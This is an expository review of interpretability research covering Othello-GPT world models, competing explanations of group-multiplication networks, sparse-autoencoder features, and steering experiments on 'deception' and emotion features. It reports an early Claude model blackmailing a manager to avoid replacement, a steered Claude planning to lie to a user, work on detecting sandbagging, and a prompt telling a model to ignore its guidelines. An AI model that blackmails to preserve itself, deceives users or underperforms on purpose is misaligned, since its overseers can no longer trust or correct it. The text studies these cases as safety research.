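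In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained new models on ordinary Othello and on variants with different rules, such as one where trapped discs disappear. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked in every game. In models trained on two games, the directions found for one game could also edit the board in the other, almost as well as that game's own directions.

These results make it very unlikely that the finding was a quirk of one network. But Chawla and colleagues took their categories from the earlier work, so they confirmed that those categories are useful but did not test whether different ones would be better. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) proposes a further change, treating the square and the owner of its disc as two separate concepts instead of training unrelated probes for each square.

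People still disagree about what to call the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a network that maintains an internal model of something outside it. In *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell accepts that there is some evidence of world models in networks trained on narrow domains, but also sees evidence that their abilities come from large "bags of heuristics". She adds that nobody has defined "world model" rigorously.

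Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because a network can use crude local rules to compute an accurate board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, three of the original authors, tried to settle what "world model" means. On its definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function of its activations gives a simplified description of the world. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same description, and as causal only if it also helps determine the output.

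If "simple" means linear, Othello-GPT has a world model of "mine" and "yours" but not of black and white. So even under a formal definition, whether a model has a world model depends on which description the researcher tries. For worlds messier than a board game, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest allowing any description that a person can understand, which they admit is vague. They also acknowledge that Othello-GPT uses brittle heuristics alongside its representation of the board.

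The choice of words matters most when it leads people to expect something the experiments haven't tested. Someone who hears that a network has a model of the board may expect it to use that model for other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested this by training Othello models further on small sets of new examples and checking whether they generalised according to the state of the board. The models did this poorly, although they had made legal moves almost every time in the original task. The interventions still show that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to choose moves, but this result suggests that the term "world model" implies more than those interventions can support.

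## Two algorithms read from the same networks

In the Othello case, the second team could explain why the first team's probes had failed, but a dispute over a simpler task was harder to settle. Two teams trained the same kind of small network on the same mathematical task and disagreed about which algorithm it used. Neel Nanda, who had helped correct the Othello account, co-wrote the first of these explanations, which the second team rejected.

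### The task

A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get another member. One member must leave everything unchanged, for every member there must be one that undoes it, and (*ab*)*c* must equal *a*(*bc*). The six ways of rearranging three cards form a group whose rule is to do one rearrangement after the other. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB, so the order matters.

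The networks learned the group of 120 rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects. The input is a pair of permutations, $a$ and $b$, and the correct output is their product $ab$. In the set-up that *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes, the network trains on a random 40% of the 14,400 pairs and has to answer the other 8,640. It has one hidden layer and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

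$$\text{score}(c) = \beta(c) + \sum_i u_i(c)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(l_i(a) + r_i(b)\big).$$

Neuron $i$ adds a number that depends on $a$ to a number that depends on $b$ and replaces a negative total with zero. The last layer multiplies the result by a weight for each possible answer. Anyone can read all these numbers, so the dispute was about which algorithm the calculation implements.

### Matrices or cosets

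In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A *representation* assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The simplest useful one, the sign, assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Another assigns each permutation a 5×5 matrix of zeros and ones that records where each object goes. Removing a redundant dimension leaves the 4×4 "standard" representation. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones.

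On this account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each answer by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is the right answer, the two matrices cancel to give the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

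*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found no matrix multiplication except in the trivial case of the sign. Its account uses subgroups, smaller groups inside the main one, such as the 24 permutations that leave the fifth object in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a *coset*, such as the 24 permutations that move the fifth object to the first place.

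Suppose a neuron checks whether $ab$ moves an object from place 1 to place 5. The first permutation to act moves the object from place 1 to some place $m$, and the second moves whatever is in some place $n$ to place 5. The object therefore ends up in place 5 only if $m = n$. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron adds the value of $n$ and subtracts the value of $m$, so a total of zero means the product is in the coset. Any other total rules the coset out, and the last layer then favours answers outside it. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative totals that ReLU removes. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of places, and together they identify a single permutation.

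These algorithms sound quite different, but they give nearly the same scores. Suppose the right answer puts the objects in the order BACED.

| Candidate answer | Trace in the standard representation | Cosets shared with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| BACED | 4 | 5 |
| BACDE | 2 | 3 |
| ABCDE | 0 | 1 |
| ACBDE | −1 | 0 |

The cosets here are the 25 sets of the form "this object goes to this place", so the last column counts the objects that go to the same place in both answers. The trace is always one less than that count, so scores that follow the trace are equally good evidence that a network counts shared cosets.

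### What each team measured

Chughtai and colleagues had a theory before they had results. They credit Sam Marks with the core idea of the algorithm, and say the project started from a conversation with him and Joe Benton at a party. They took their tests largely from Nanda's earlier work on modular addition (adding hours on a clock), where the network's sines and cosines turned out to be entries of representation matrices. So they measured how much of each part of the network fitted a representation.

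In the main network, the sign and standard representations accounted for nearly all the variance in the input weights and 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that matched $\rho(ab)$ in the standard representation raised the loss, the error that training minimises, from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing what counted as noise under the theory did no harm. But these tests didn't show how a layer of ReLU neurons could multiply two matrices.

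Stander and colleagues also began by noticing that parts of the network matched particular representations. They then looked at single neurons before the ReLU step and found a neuron whose inputs took only a few values, one for each coset of a 20-member subgroup. This led them to measure how much each neuron's inputs vary within cosets, and they tested all 156 subgroups on every neuron to find the best match. For most neurons the measure was below a millionth, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, even though choosing the best of 156 subgroups makes chance matches more likely. When they removed the neurons that matched no subgroup, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks and fell to 98% or 99% in the other two.

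Each team had therefore built a measure of the structure its own theory described, found that structure, and confirmed it by removing parts of the network. Stander and colleagues also reviewed the rival evidence point by point. The table combines their comparison with a later one by Wu and colleagues, whose work I describe below.

| Finding | Follows from the matrix account | Follows from the coset account |
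|---|---|---|
| Scores follow the trace | Yes | Yes |
| The network works without the parts treated as noise | Yes | Yes |
| Each neuron uses one irreducible representation | Yes | Only partly |
| Each neuron's inputs take one value per coset | No | Yes |
| Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss | No | Yes |

This history doesn't prove that prior theories caused the disagreement. Stander and colleagues started from the same observation as Chughtai and colleagues but moved away from the earlier explanation, so a theory can guide the first measurements without determining the conclusion. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar change. The work began with the expectation that networks would use the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders, and early results agreed. Further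 results didn't fit exact cosets, so the revised theory uses approximate ones.

### Judging an explanation by what it proves

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons work together.

They first showed that the interventions supported the coset account less than they had seemed to. They repeated the interventions on networks that add hours on a 53-hour clock. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so the coset account can't apply. The interventions still changed performance in the same directions. Reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing both did no harm, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss. The original predictions would therefore have come true even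 for a network that used a different algorithm. If networks do use approximate cosets on clocks, as the 2025 paper argues, the two kinds of network may have more in common than this comparison assumes. Even so, the interventions can't show that a network uses exact cosets.

Wu and colleagues then found a pattern that connects the two accounts. In the standard representation, five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space stand for the five objects, and each permutation's matrix moves these points onto one another. (For four objects, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron.) Each neuron uses a pair of these points, one for each input. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) notes that, in general, a whole matrix can distinguish more permutations than its effect on one point can. In the standard representation, we can identify a permutation from its whole matrix, but only its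 coset from where one point goes. So such a neuron will match both a representation and a set of cosets.

This also explained a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned the standard representation much more often than another of the same size. The standard representation needs only five points, so 25 neurons can cover every pair, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons.

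To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues asked how much accuracy each one lets us prove, and how cheaply. Anyone can establish a network's accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs, which requires no understanding. A good explanation should provide a shortcut. Their program works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer is ahead of the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
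3. It calculates the most that the differences between the idealised network and the real one could reduce that lead.
4. It counts a pair as proved if some of the lead must remain.

For example, if the right answer leads by 5 points and the differences can remove at most 3, the real network must get that pair right. If they could remove 8, the program proves nothing about the pair. The program allows for every difference from the real network, so a false explanation produces a low guarantee rather than a false one.

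Symmetry reduces the work. If the explanation is right, the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so checking one pair covers the rest. The total work then grows with the square of the group's size instead of its cube.

On 100 networks, trying every pair took an average of 2.20 seconds and gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 100%. The program based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 50.4%, but the guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The guarantee from the coset account was 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, since it doesn't specify the ReLU step.

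This test is harder to pass by accident than the interventions were, and it exposed gaps in the team's own theory. When the team inspected the 100 networks, 45 departed from its explanation in ways it could identify, and it claims to understand only about half. But someone still has to turn a verbal explanation into a program, and the same team did this for both its own theory and its rival's. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset account may have been too harsh, and that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation. It would be fairer for each team to write the program for its own account.

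Later work mostly treats the dispute as resolved. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. The proof covers a simplified network that squares its inputs instead of using ReLU and trains on every pair. It supports what Chughtai and colleagues observed about neurons, but not their claim that the network multiplies matrices. Which representations a network learns still varies with its random initialization, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem.

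### Many explanations for one small network

Further evidence helped to reconcile the two accounts of group multiplication, but that may not always happen. Evidence about a network can fit more than one explanation, just as Jung's single case fitted both Freud's theory and Adler's. The choice then depends on something else, such as which explanation the researcher thought of first. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) advises researchers to describe the whole set of explanations that fit and to work out what further evidence could narrow it.

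In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how large the problem can be. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either case.

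The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have two readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If we count anything above 0.25 as "on", the neuron computes whether at least one input is 1, but if we count only values above 0.75, it computes whether both are. Later neurons rule out some combinations of readings, but many remain.

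Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction. They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps when the researchers intervened on them. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a total of 159 different mappings. So intervention, which is usually the strongest evidence in interpretability, did not single out one algorithm.

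Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places in a network as two incompatible explanations. A reader who cares only about the algorithm would merge many of them. The networks are also tiny, and large language models may allow fewer alternative explanations, though nobody has shown this. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them to one.

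### Different features from the same activations

The features themselves can also depend on an arbitrary choice, the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only these numbers. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in another and counted the two as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

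Two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, had about 33,000 features each and shared 42% of them. Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, had about 131,000 features each and shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Unshared features had lower-scoring labels on average, but some of their labels scored well. One feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder was active on fragments of words, often in foreign languages. Someone who found only the first feature could label it accurately without suspecting that another training run would not have produced it.

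Overlap depends on the method. An older type of autoencoder, which uses ReLU and penalizes total activation, showed more overlap, and earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

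A team can therefore choose which autoencoder to report as well as which features, so readers also need to know how many autoencoders it trained and whether the published features appeared in the others.

### Saying what would single out an explanation

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers state their *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which the evidence would support the claimed mechanism over its rivals. Economists routinely do this when they claim that one thing causes another. Researchers would say whether they are making a causal claim, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed.

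Lin and Liu read ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They chose the papers deliberately, so their result isn't an estimate for the field. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section. This adds little, because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section wouldn't normally appear. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

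The proposal would have helped in the group dispute. Stander and colleagues could have written, "We assume that a network using another algorithm would respond differently to these interventions." Readers would then have seen at once that the next step was to test the interventions on such a network, as Wu and colleagues later did.

Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. They also distinguish causal relevance from causal role, since an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden loss disturbs other regions, so the silencing result alone would suggest the wrong role. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a part performs and work out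 which other quantities should and should not change when they disturb it.

Underdetermination doesn't make every claim about a mechanism untestable. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out when a limited number of experiments can establish one. Let $D^*$ be the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials will help. Otherwise, the number of trials needed on average is at least

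$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $D^*$ at 0.1, that is about 30 trials.

In one of their examples, two networks have identical inputs and outputs but different internal connections. Watching the outputs gives a $D^*$ of zero, while recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials. They also certified 220 of 223 claims about language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. But their claims about circuits are narrow. One example is the claim that some set of at most three attention heads is enough to carry the answer. Certifying this doesn't show that the set is unique or what algorithm the heads carry out.

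### Whether several explanations can be true

One reply is that we shouldn't expect a single explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) objects to the search for one true way to divide a network into parts, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as carving networks at their joints. Biologists explain a heart in terms of pumping, muscle cells or proteins, depending on what they want to know, and these explanations don't compete.

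This reply works when the explanations answer different questions or when one follows from another. The observations about group networks meet this condition. Each neuron matches a representation and also treats the members of a coset alike, and Wu and colleagues showed how both facts follow from one structure. Sparse autoencoders may offer another example. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features change between training runs while the larger subspaces they occupy stay much the same, so a claim about a subspace may hold across runs even when a claim about one feature doesn't.

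The reply that both teams were right in their own way fails when two explanations describe the same step at the same level and disagree about it. The hidden layer either computes the product of two matrices or it doesn't, and accepting the reply would have removed the reason to look further. Méloux and colleagues ruled it out in advance by fixing the level of description and the behaviour to be explained.

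Researchers could also stop looking for the true explanation and settle for a useful one. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if an explanation predicts behaviour or helps people control it. Someone who uses a feature to steer a model can accept that another autoencoder might not have found it. But some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and use the list to check that the model will never lie. They need a complete list, and their autoencoder may have missed the feature that matters.

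## Features labelled deception and a model's reports of experience

Even with a complete list of a model's features, researchers checking whether it is lying need to know that a feature labelled "deception" is related to the model's own deception. The label may come from texts that were only about liars, and reading more into it would risk James's psychologist's fallacy. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) relied on such labels to ask whether language models are sincere when they deny having experiences.

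### Steering the answer

Berg and colleagues first looked for a prompt that doesn't mention consciousness but makes models report experiences. They told the model to "focus on any focus itself", to keep feeding its output back into its input, and to avoid abstract, third-person explanations. They then asked it what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. A second language model, which saw only this question and the answer, judged whether the answer reported an experience.

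Six of the seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models reported experience in at least 96% of 50 trials, and the seventh did in 66%. The team also tried three comparisons: a prompt to write about Roman history, a prompt to generate ideas about consciousness, and no preparation. Under these conditions, six of the models almost never reported experience. Claude 4 Opus, however, reported it in every trial without preparation and in 82% after the history prompt.

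The experimental prompt banned third-person explanations, which rules out much of the language of an ordinary denial. None of the comparison prompts had this ban, so the reports may have come partly from the instruction about how to write.

The second experiment required access to a model's activations, so the team used Llama 3.3 70B and a sparse autoencoder from the interpretability company Goodfire. They picked features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-referential prompt, they suppressed or amplified two to four of these features at once and asked the model, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" They told it to answer as honestly as possible.

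Llama's output was yes in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed, and in 16% with them amplified. Steering six features one at a time produced the same pattern.

The team also steered the features while Llama answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama answered 44% truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified, and it was more truthful under suppression in 28 of the 29 categories the team could compare.

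AE Studio, where Berg and colleagues work, argues in its summary that if the reports were simple role-play, amplifying these features should have produced more such reports, but it produced fewer. Berg and colleagues therefore suggested that models "may be roleplaying their denials of experience". They left open whether the reports reflect experience or a sophisticated simulation of it.

### What else the features might do

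The features may govern honesty, as Berg and colleagues suggest, or something else that happens to change the answer. These possibilities make different predictions.

| What the features govern | What suppressing them should do | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Bring answers into line with what the model represents as true | Use a probe to read what the model represents as true while it answers |
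| Trained disclaimers | Remove scripted denials, including correct ones | Ask whether it has a body, and repeat the experiment on a model without this training |
| Playing the assistant | Let the model write like a human narrator | Ask about its childhood |
| Agreement | Produce more "yes" answers to related questions, however worded | Ask whether it *lacks* consciousness |
| Nothing in particular | Change answers no more than other features would | Steer random features equally hard |

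An honest Llama should still say that it has no body and had no childhood. Questions about these would therefore help to separate honesty from the next two readings, and they have known answers, unlike the question about consciousness.

The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence for the honesty reading because it tests behaviour instead of relying on the features' labels. But it compares suppression only with amplification, so the gap could look the same if amplification made Llama less truthful and suppression did nothing.

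Another result is harder to reconcile with the honesty reading. The team repeated the steering after the three comparison prompts, with 20 trials each, and Llama never reported experience under either suppression or amplification. If it had been lying when it denied experience after the Roman history prompt, suppressing deception should have produced some admissions. Berg and colleagues could reply that Llama has experience to report only during self-reference. But then the denials after the other prompts were honest, which conflicts with the paper's suggestion that their stock wording is a sign of performance.

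Kaiser and Enderby (2026) looked for signs of lying more directly in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*. They trained classifiers on the activations of models answering questions with known answers. For some of the training data, they told the model to always say yes or always say no, so that a classifier had to learn the correct answer and not just predict the model's next word. They then asked the models roughly 50 questions, such as whether there is something it is like to be the model.

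Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model that Berg and colleagues steered, gave "yes" an average probability of 0.23. The main classifier gave "yes" 0.21, so there was no sign that the model's denials were untruthful. When Kaiser and Enderby forced another model, Qwen3-32B, to say yes, this classifier still mostly indicated no. A second classifier followed the forced answers, and its probability of "yes" rose from about 0.15 to 0.77. Kaiser and Enderby trusted the first classifier because it was also more accurate on questions with known answers. That is reasonable, but their conclusion depends on that choice.

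They call what the classifier reads a "belief", which is another mental word. Unlike "deception", this label comes with stated conditions. One is that answers should stay consistent when a question is negated, and they report that their evidence only partly meets it.

The two results don't contradict each other, because Kaiser and Enderby did not use the self-referential prompt. They suggest that the prompt may create a state that is otherwise absent, or that the "deception features" track compliance with the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the second view, suppressing these features changes what the model represents as true about itself and reveals nothing hidden. They also propose running their classifiers after the self-referential prompt, which would be the most useful next test. Even if a classifier classified the denials as truthful, that would show only that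 the model represents them as true, which training could also have caused.

To address the objection about training, Berg and colleagues applied the same steering to violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts, where training also discourages certain answers. Suppressing the features didn't loosen the model's behaviour, and average ratings stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is good evidence that the features don't control obedience to training in general, but they might still control whether the model follows its training on what to say about itself.

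In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted phrases in the training data of small open models and found that training on self-description can be quite specific. "As an AI language model" occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in a large collection of general text, but about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the example dialogues that developers used to train the assistant. When Šekrst asked the finished assistant, OLMo 2, whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 trials. It said yes in 19 of 25 when the question told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, an instruction that contains no information about whether the model is conscious.

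A test on Llama could build on *As a Language Model* (2026), which found that the formatting around a chat can switch this voice on, and that adding a single direction to the activations does the same. Researchers could measure how much the "deception" features overlap with such a direction. Alieksieienko (2026), a self-published paper, reports replicating the experience-report finding in four models and finding that the directions associated with self-reference were nearly perpendicular to those for truth and refusal. This hints that self-reference has a separate mechanism, but it doesn't show what Goodfire's features do.

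A related experiment gives the agreement reading some support. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested whether steering makes Llama and Qwen models say yes to everything. It generally didn't, but "yes" became much more common for absurd questions close to the topic under study. In Berg and colleagues' main test, answering "yes" always meant claiming to be conscious. The absence of such reports after the other prompts counts against a general tendency to agree, but not against one limited to this context.

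Suppressing deception features may also make models attribute minds more freely. Šekrst describes work in which safety training made models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects, and changing the models' activations reversed this. It would be worth testing this possibility by asking the steered Llama whether a river is conscious.

Berg and colleagues report no comparison with random or unrelated features. Suppressing and amplifying the features had opposite effects, so simple damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, but without that comparison we can't tell how unusual these features are. The forum post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* used Goodfire's features for the same model to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Features with relevant labels, such as deception, worked only slightly better than unrelated ones,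 and the results were mixed. The task was different, but this is a reason not to assume that the labels are accurate.

Even if labelled features had a clearly larger effect than random ones, that would not prove the label right. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), removing 200 selected features from a model had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but it induced hallucinations rather than making the model better at refusing questions it couldn't answer.

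The original experiment is now harder to repeat exactly. Goodfire has deprecated its interface for steering features, according to a February 2026 notice on the company's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

### The same result without the word

If Goodfire had published only numbers for its features, we would describe this experiment's result in terms of, say, feature 4,112 and its companions. After the self-referential prompt, Llama said it was conscious in 96% of trials with these features turned down and in 16% with them turned up. It never reported experience after the other prompts. It answered a set of tricky questions more truthfully with the features turned down than up.

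Most people would ask what feature 4,112 does, and few would conclude from this that Llama lies about being conscious. The original conclusion also depends on assuming that turning the feature down makes the model honest about itself, and the word "deception" makes that sound like something we already know. If the label were "keeping to the assistant's script", the same percentages would suggest that Llama had dropped its script, and if it were "negation", that Llama had become less likely to write "not".

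The last label is plausible. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists the ten "deception-related" features that occurred most often in its experiments. Their labels include "Negation", "Negation and inability" and "Data privacy" as well as "Hiding or concealing". These are not Goodfire's features, but the list shows how much a heading like "deception-related" can cover.

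The argument against role-play also depends on the labels, because fewer reports under amplification count against role-play only if amplifying the features produces it. One of the six features was labelled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature", yet under amplification Llama typically answered that it was a machine or a program. A feature could be active when the model reads instructions to hide what it is, without causing the model to hide anything.

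Templeton and colleagues tested a similar label more directly. They set feature 1M/268551, which they had labelled "secrecy or discreetness", to five times its maximum activation. Claude then planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. This behaviour matches the label and so supports it. Berg and colleagues could have given Llama a harmless fact and a reason to hide it, then checked whether suppressing the features made it reveal the fact.

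Labels also tend to get stronger as people repeat them. Futurism's *I'm Sorry, Dave* reported that the team had suppressed a model's "ability to lie or roleplay", although the paper described only features "related" to deception and role-play.

Berg and colleagues called the direction of the effect surprising, so there is little sign that they simply found what they were looking for. Berg has also been open about his views. PRISM's interview notes, *Cameron Berg*, describe his move from scepticism to a credence of 20–30%. Readers can allow for that, as James asked his own readers to do. The label "deception" is harder to allow for, because sceptics and believers both read it.

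Even without the label "deception", the experiment shows that in one model, after one kind of prompt, a few features strongly affect whether the model answers yes or no to a question about consciousness, and also how truthfully it answers other questions. The answer about consciousness therefore depends on internal factors that a user can't see, so neither a yes nor a no should carry much weight on its own. Šekrst reaches a similar view from the training data, arguing that trained denials are no better evidence than trained affirmations.

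*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets a standard that would help here. It counts a self-report as introspection only if the report is accurate and what it describes helped to cause it. Changing a report by steering features shows that those features affect the report, but not that the report depends on an experience. The absence of a report is equally weak evidence about experience. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added a "pain" state to a model's activations. The state changed the model's behaviour, and they could train the model to name it. Yet their questions almost never elicited reports of it beyond those seen in the controls. Like "deception", "pain" is a mental term used as a label, and the finding would be just as informative if the label were a number.

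### Emotion words with more tests behind them

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, also used mental words, but tested them more fully. They began with 171 words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. For each emotion $e$ they computed

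$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \bar{a}$$

where $\bar{a}_e$ is the average activation over the stories for that emotion and $\bar{a}$ is the average across all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

Here the researchers chose the label before finding the direction, so nobody had to guess a name from a few snippets. But Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the method would work for many other concepts, such as hunger, so we learn little from just finding a direction for "desperate" and need to look at what the direction does.

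The researchers first checked that the directions were active on suitable passages in text they hadn't used to build them. They then varied only the dose in a message from a user who says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers, although the user still sounded cheerful. So the direction responded to the danger and not just to frightened words.

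They also tested whether the directions affect behaviour. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and that the manager responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" direction raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. Subtracting "calm" raised the rate to 66%. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the results can't be explained by negative mood in general or by the mere fact of disturbing the model. Berg and colleagues' experiment had no comparable set of contrasting features.

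A direction built from stories about desperate people makes blackmail more likely, and that finding would hold even if the direction were called 57 instead of "desperate". The label fairly describes how the team made the direction, and it led to a correct prediction. But this doesn't show that Claude is desperate, because the same directions are active for a user's emotions or a fictional character's, and the team found no version specific to the assistant.

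They also looked for a lasting emotional state that a speaker carries through a conversation. On test dialogues, a probe for 15 emotions identified the right one in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. It worked even when the speaker was hiding the emotion. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The team concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data, and did not treat the probe as evidence of a lasting state.

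Sofroniew and colleagues call their finding "functional emotions" and say that it doesn't imply any subjective experience. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, objects that categorising situations and shaping outputs are only a small part of what emotions do. Human emotions also have variable neural signatures, unlike the consistent directions in Claude. The dispute is over whether "emotion" is the right word for the findings as a whole, and its outcome wouldn't change the blackmail rates.

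## Labels found in untrained networks

Labels such as "desperate" and "deception" came from trained networks, which had learned something that a label could describe correctly or incorrectly. But some methods and readers might produce a convincing label for anything. Researchers can check for this with a *null control*, in which they run the same analysis where there is nothing to find. If they still find something, the original result is weaker evidence than it seemed.

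### The dead salmon

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, the standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted emotional situations.

The mistake in the salmon analysis was that it did not correct for the number of statistical tests it ran. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. If they run 100 independent tests on pure noise, about five will pass, and the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the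 number of tests, which here would lower it from 5% to 0.05%.

A search through features has the same problem. Suppose a team looks through 100,000 features for one about deception, and one feature in 10,000 has top examples that coincidentally suggest deception. The team will find about ten such features.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested them with null controls they called "sanity checks". They randomised the network's weights (the numbers that training sets), and some of the maps hardly changed. If a map still outlines the bird in a photograph when the network can no longer recognise birds, the outline probably comes from the photograph, however well it seems to explain the answer "bird".

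### Testing against scrambled networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against networks that lack the mechanism in question. They first measure how well the explanation fits the real network, for example by a probe's accuracy. They then randomise the network's weights, repeat the whole analysis, and do this $B$ times. The p-value is

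$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

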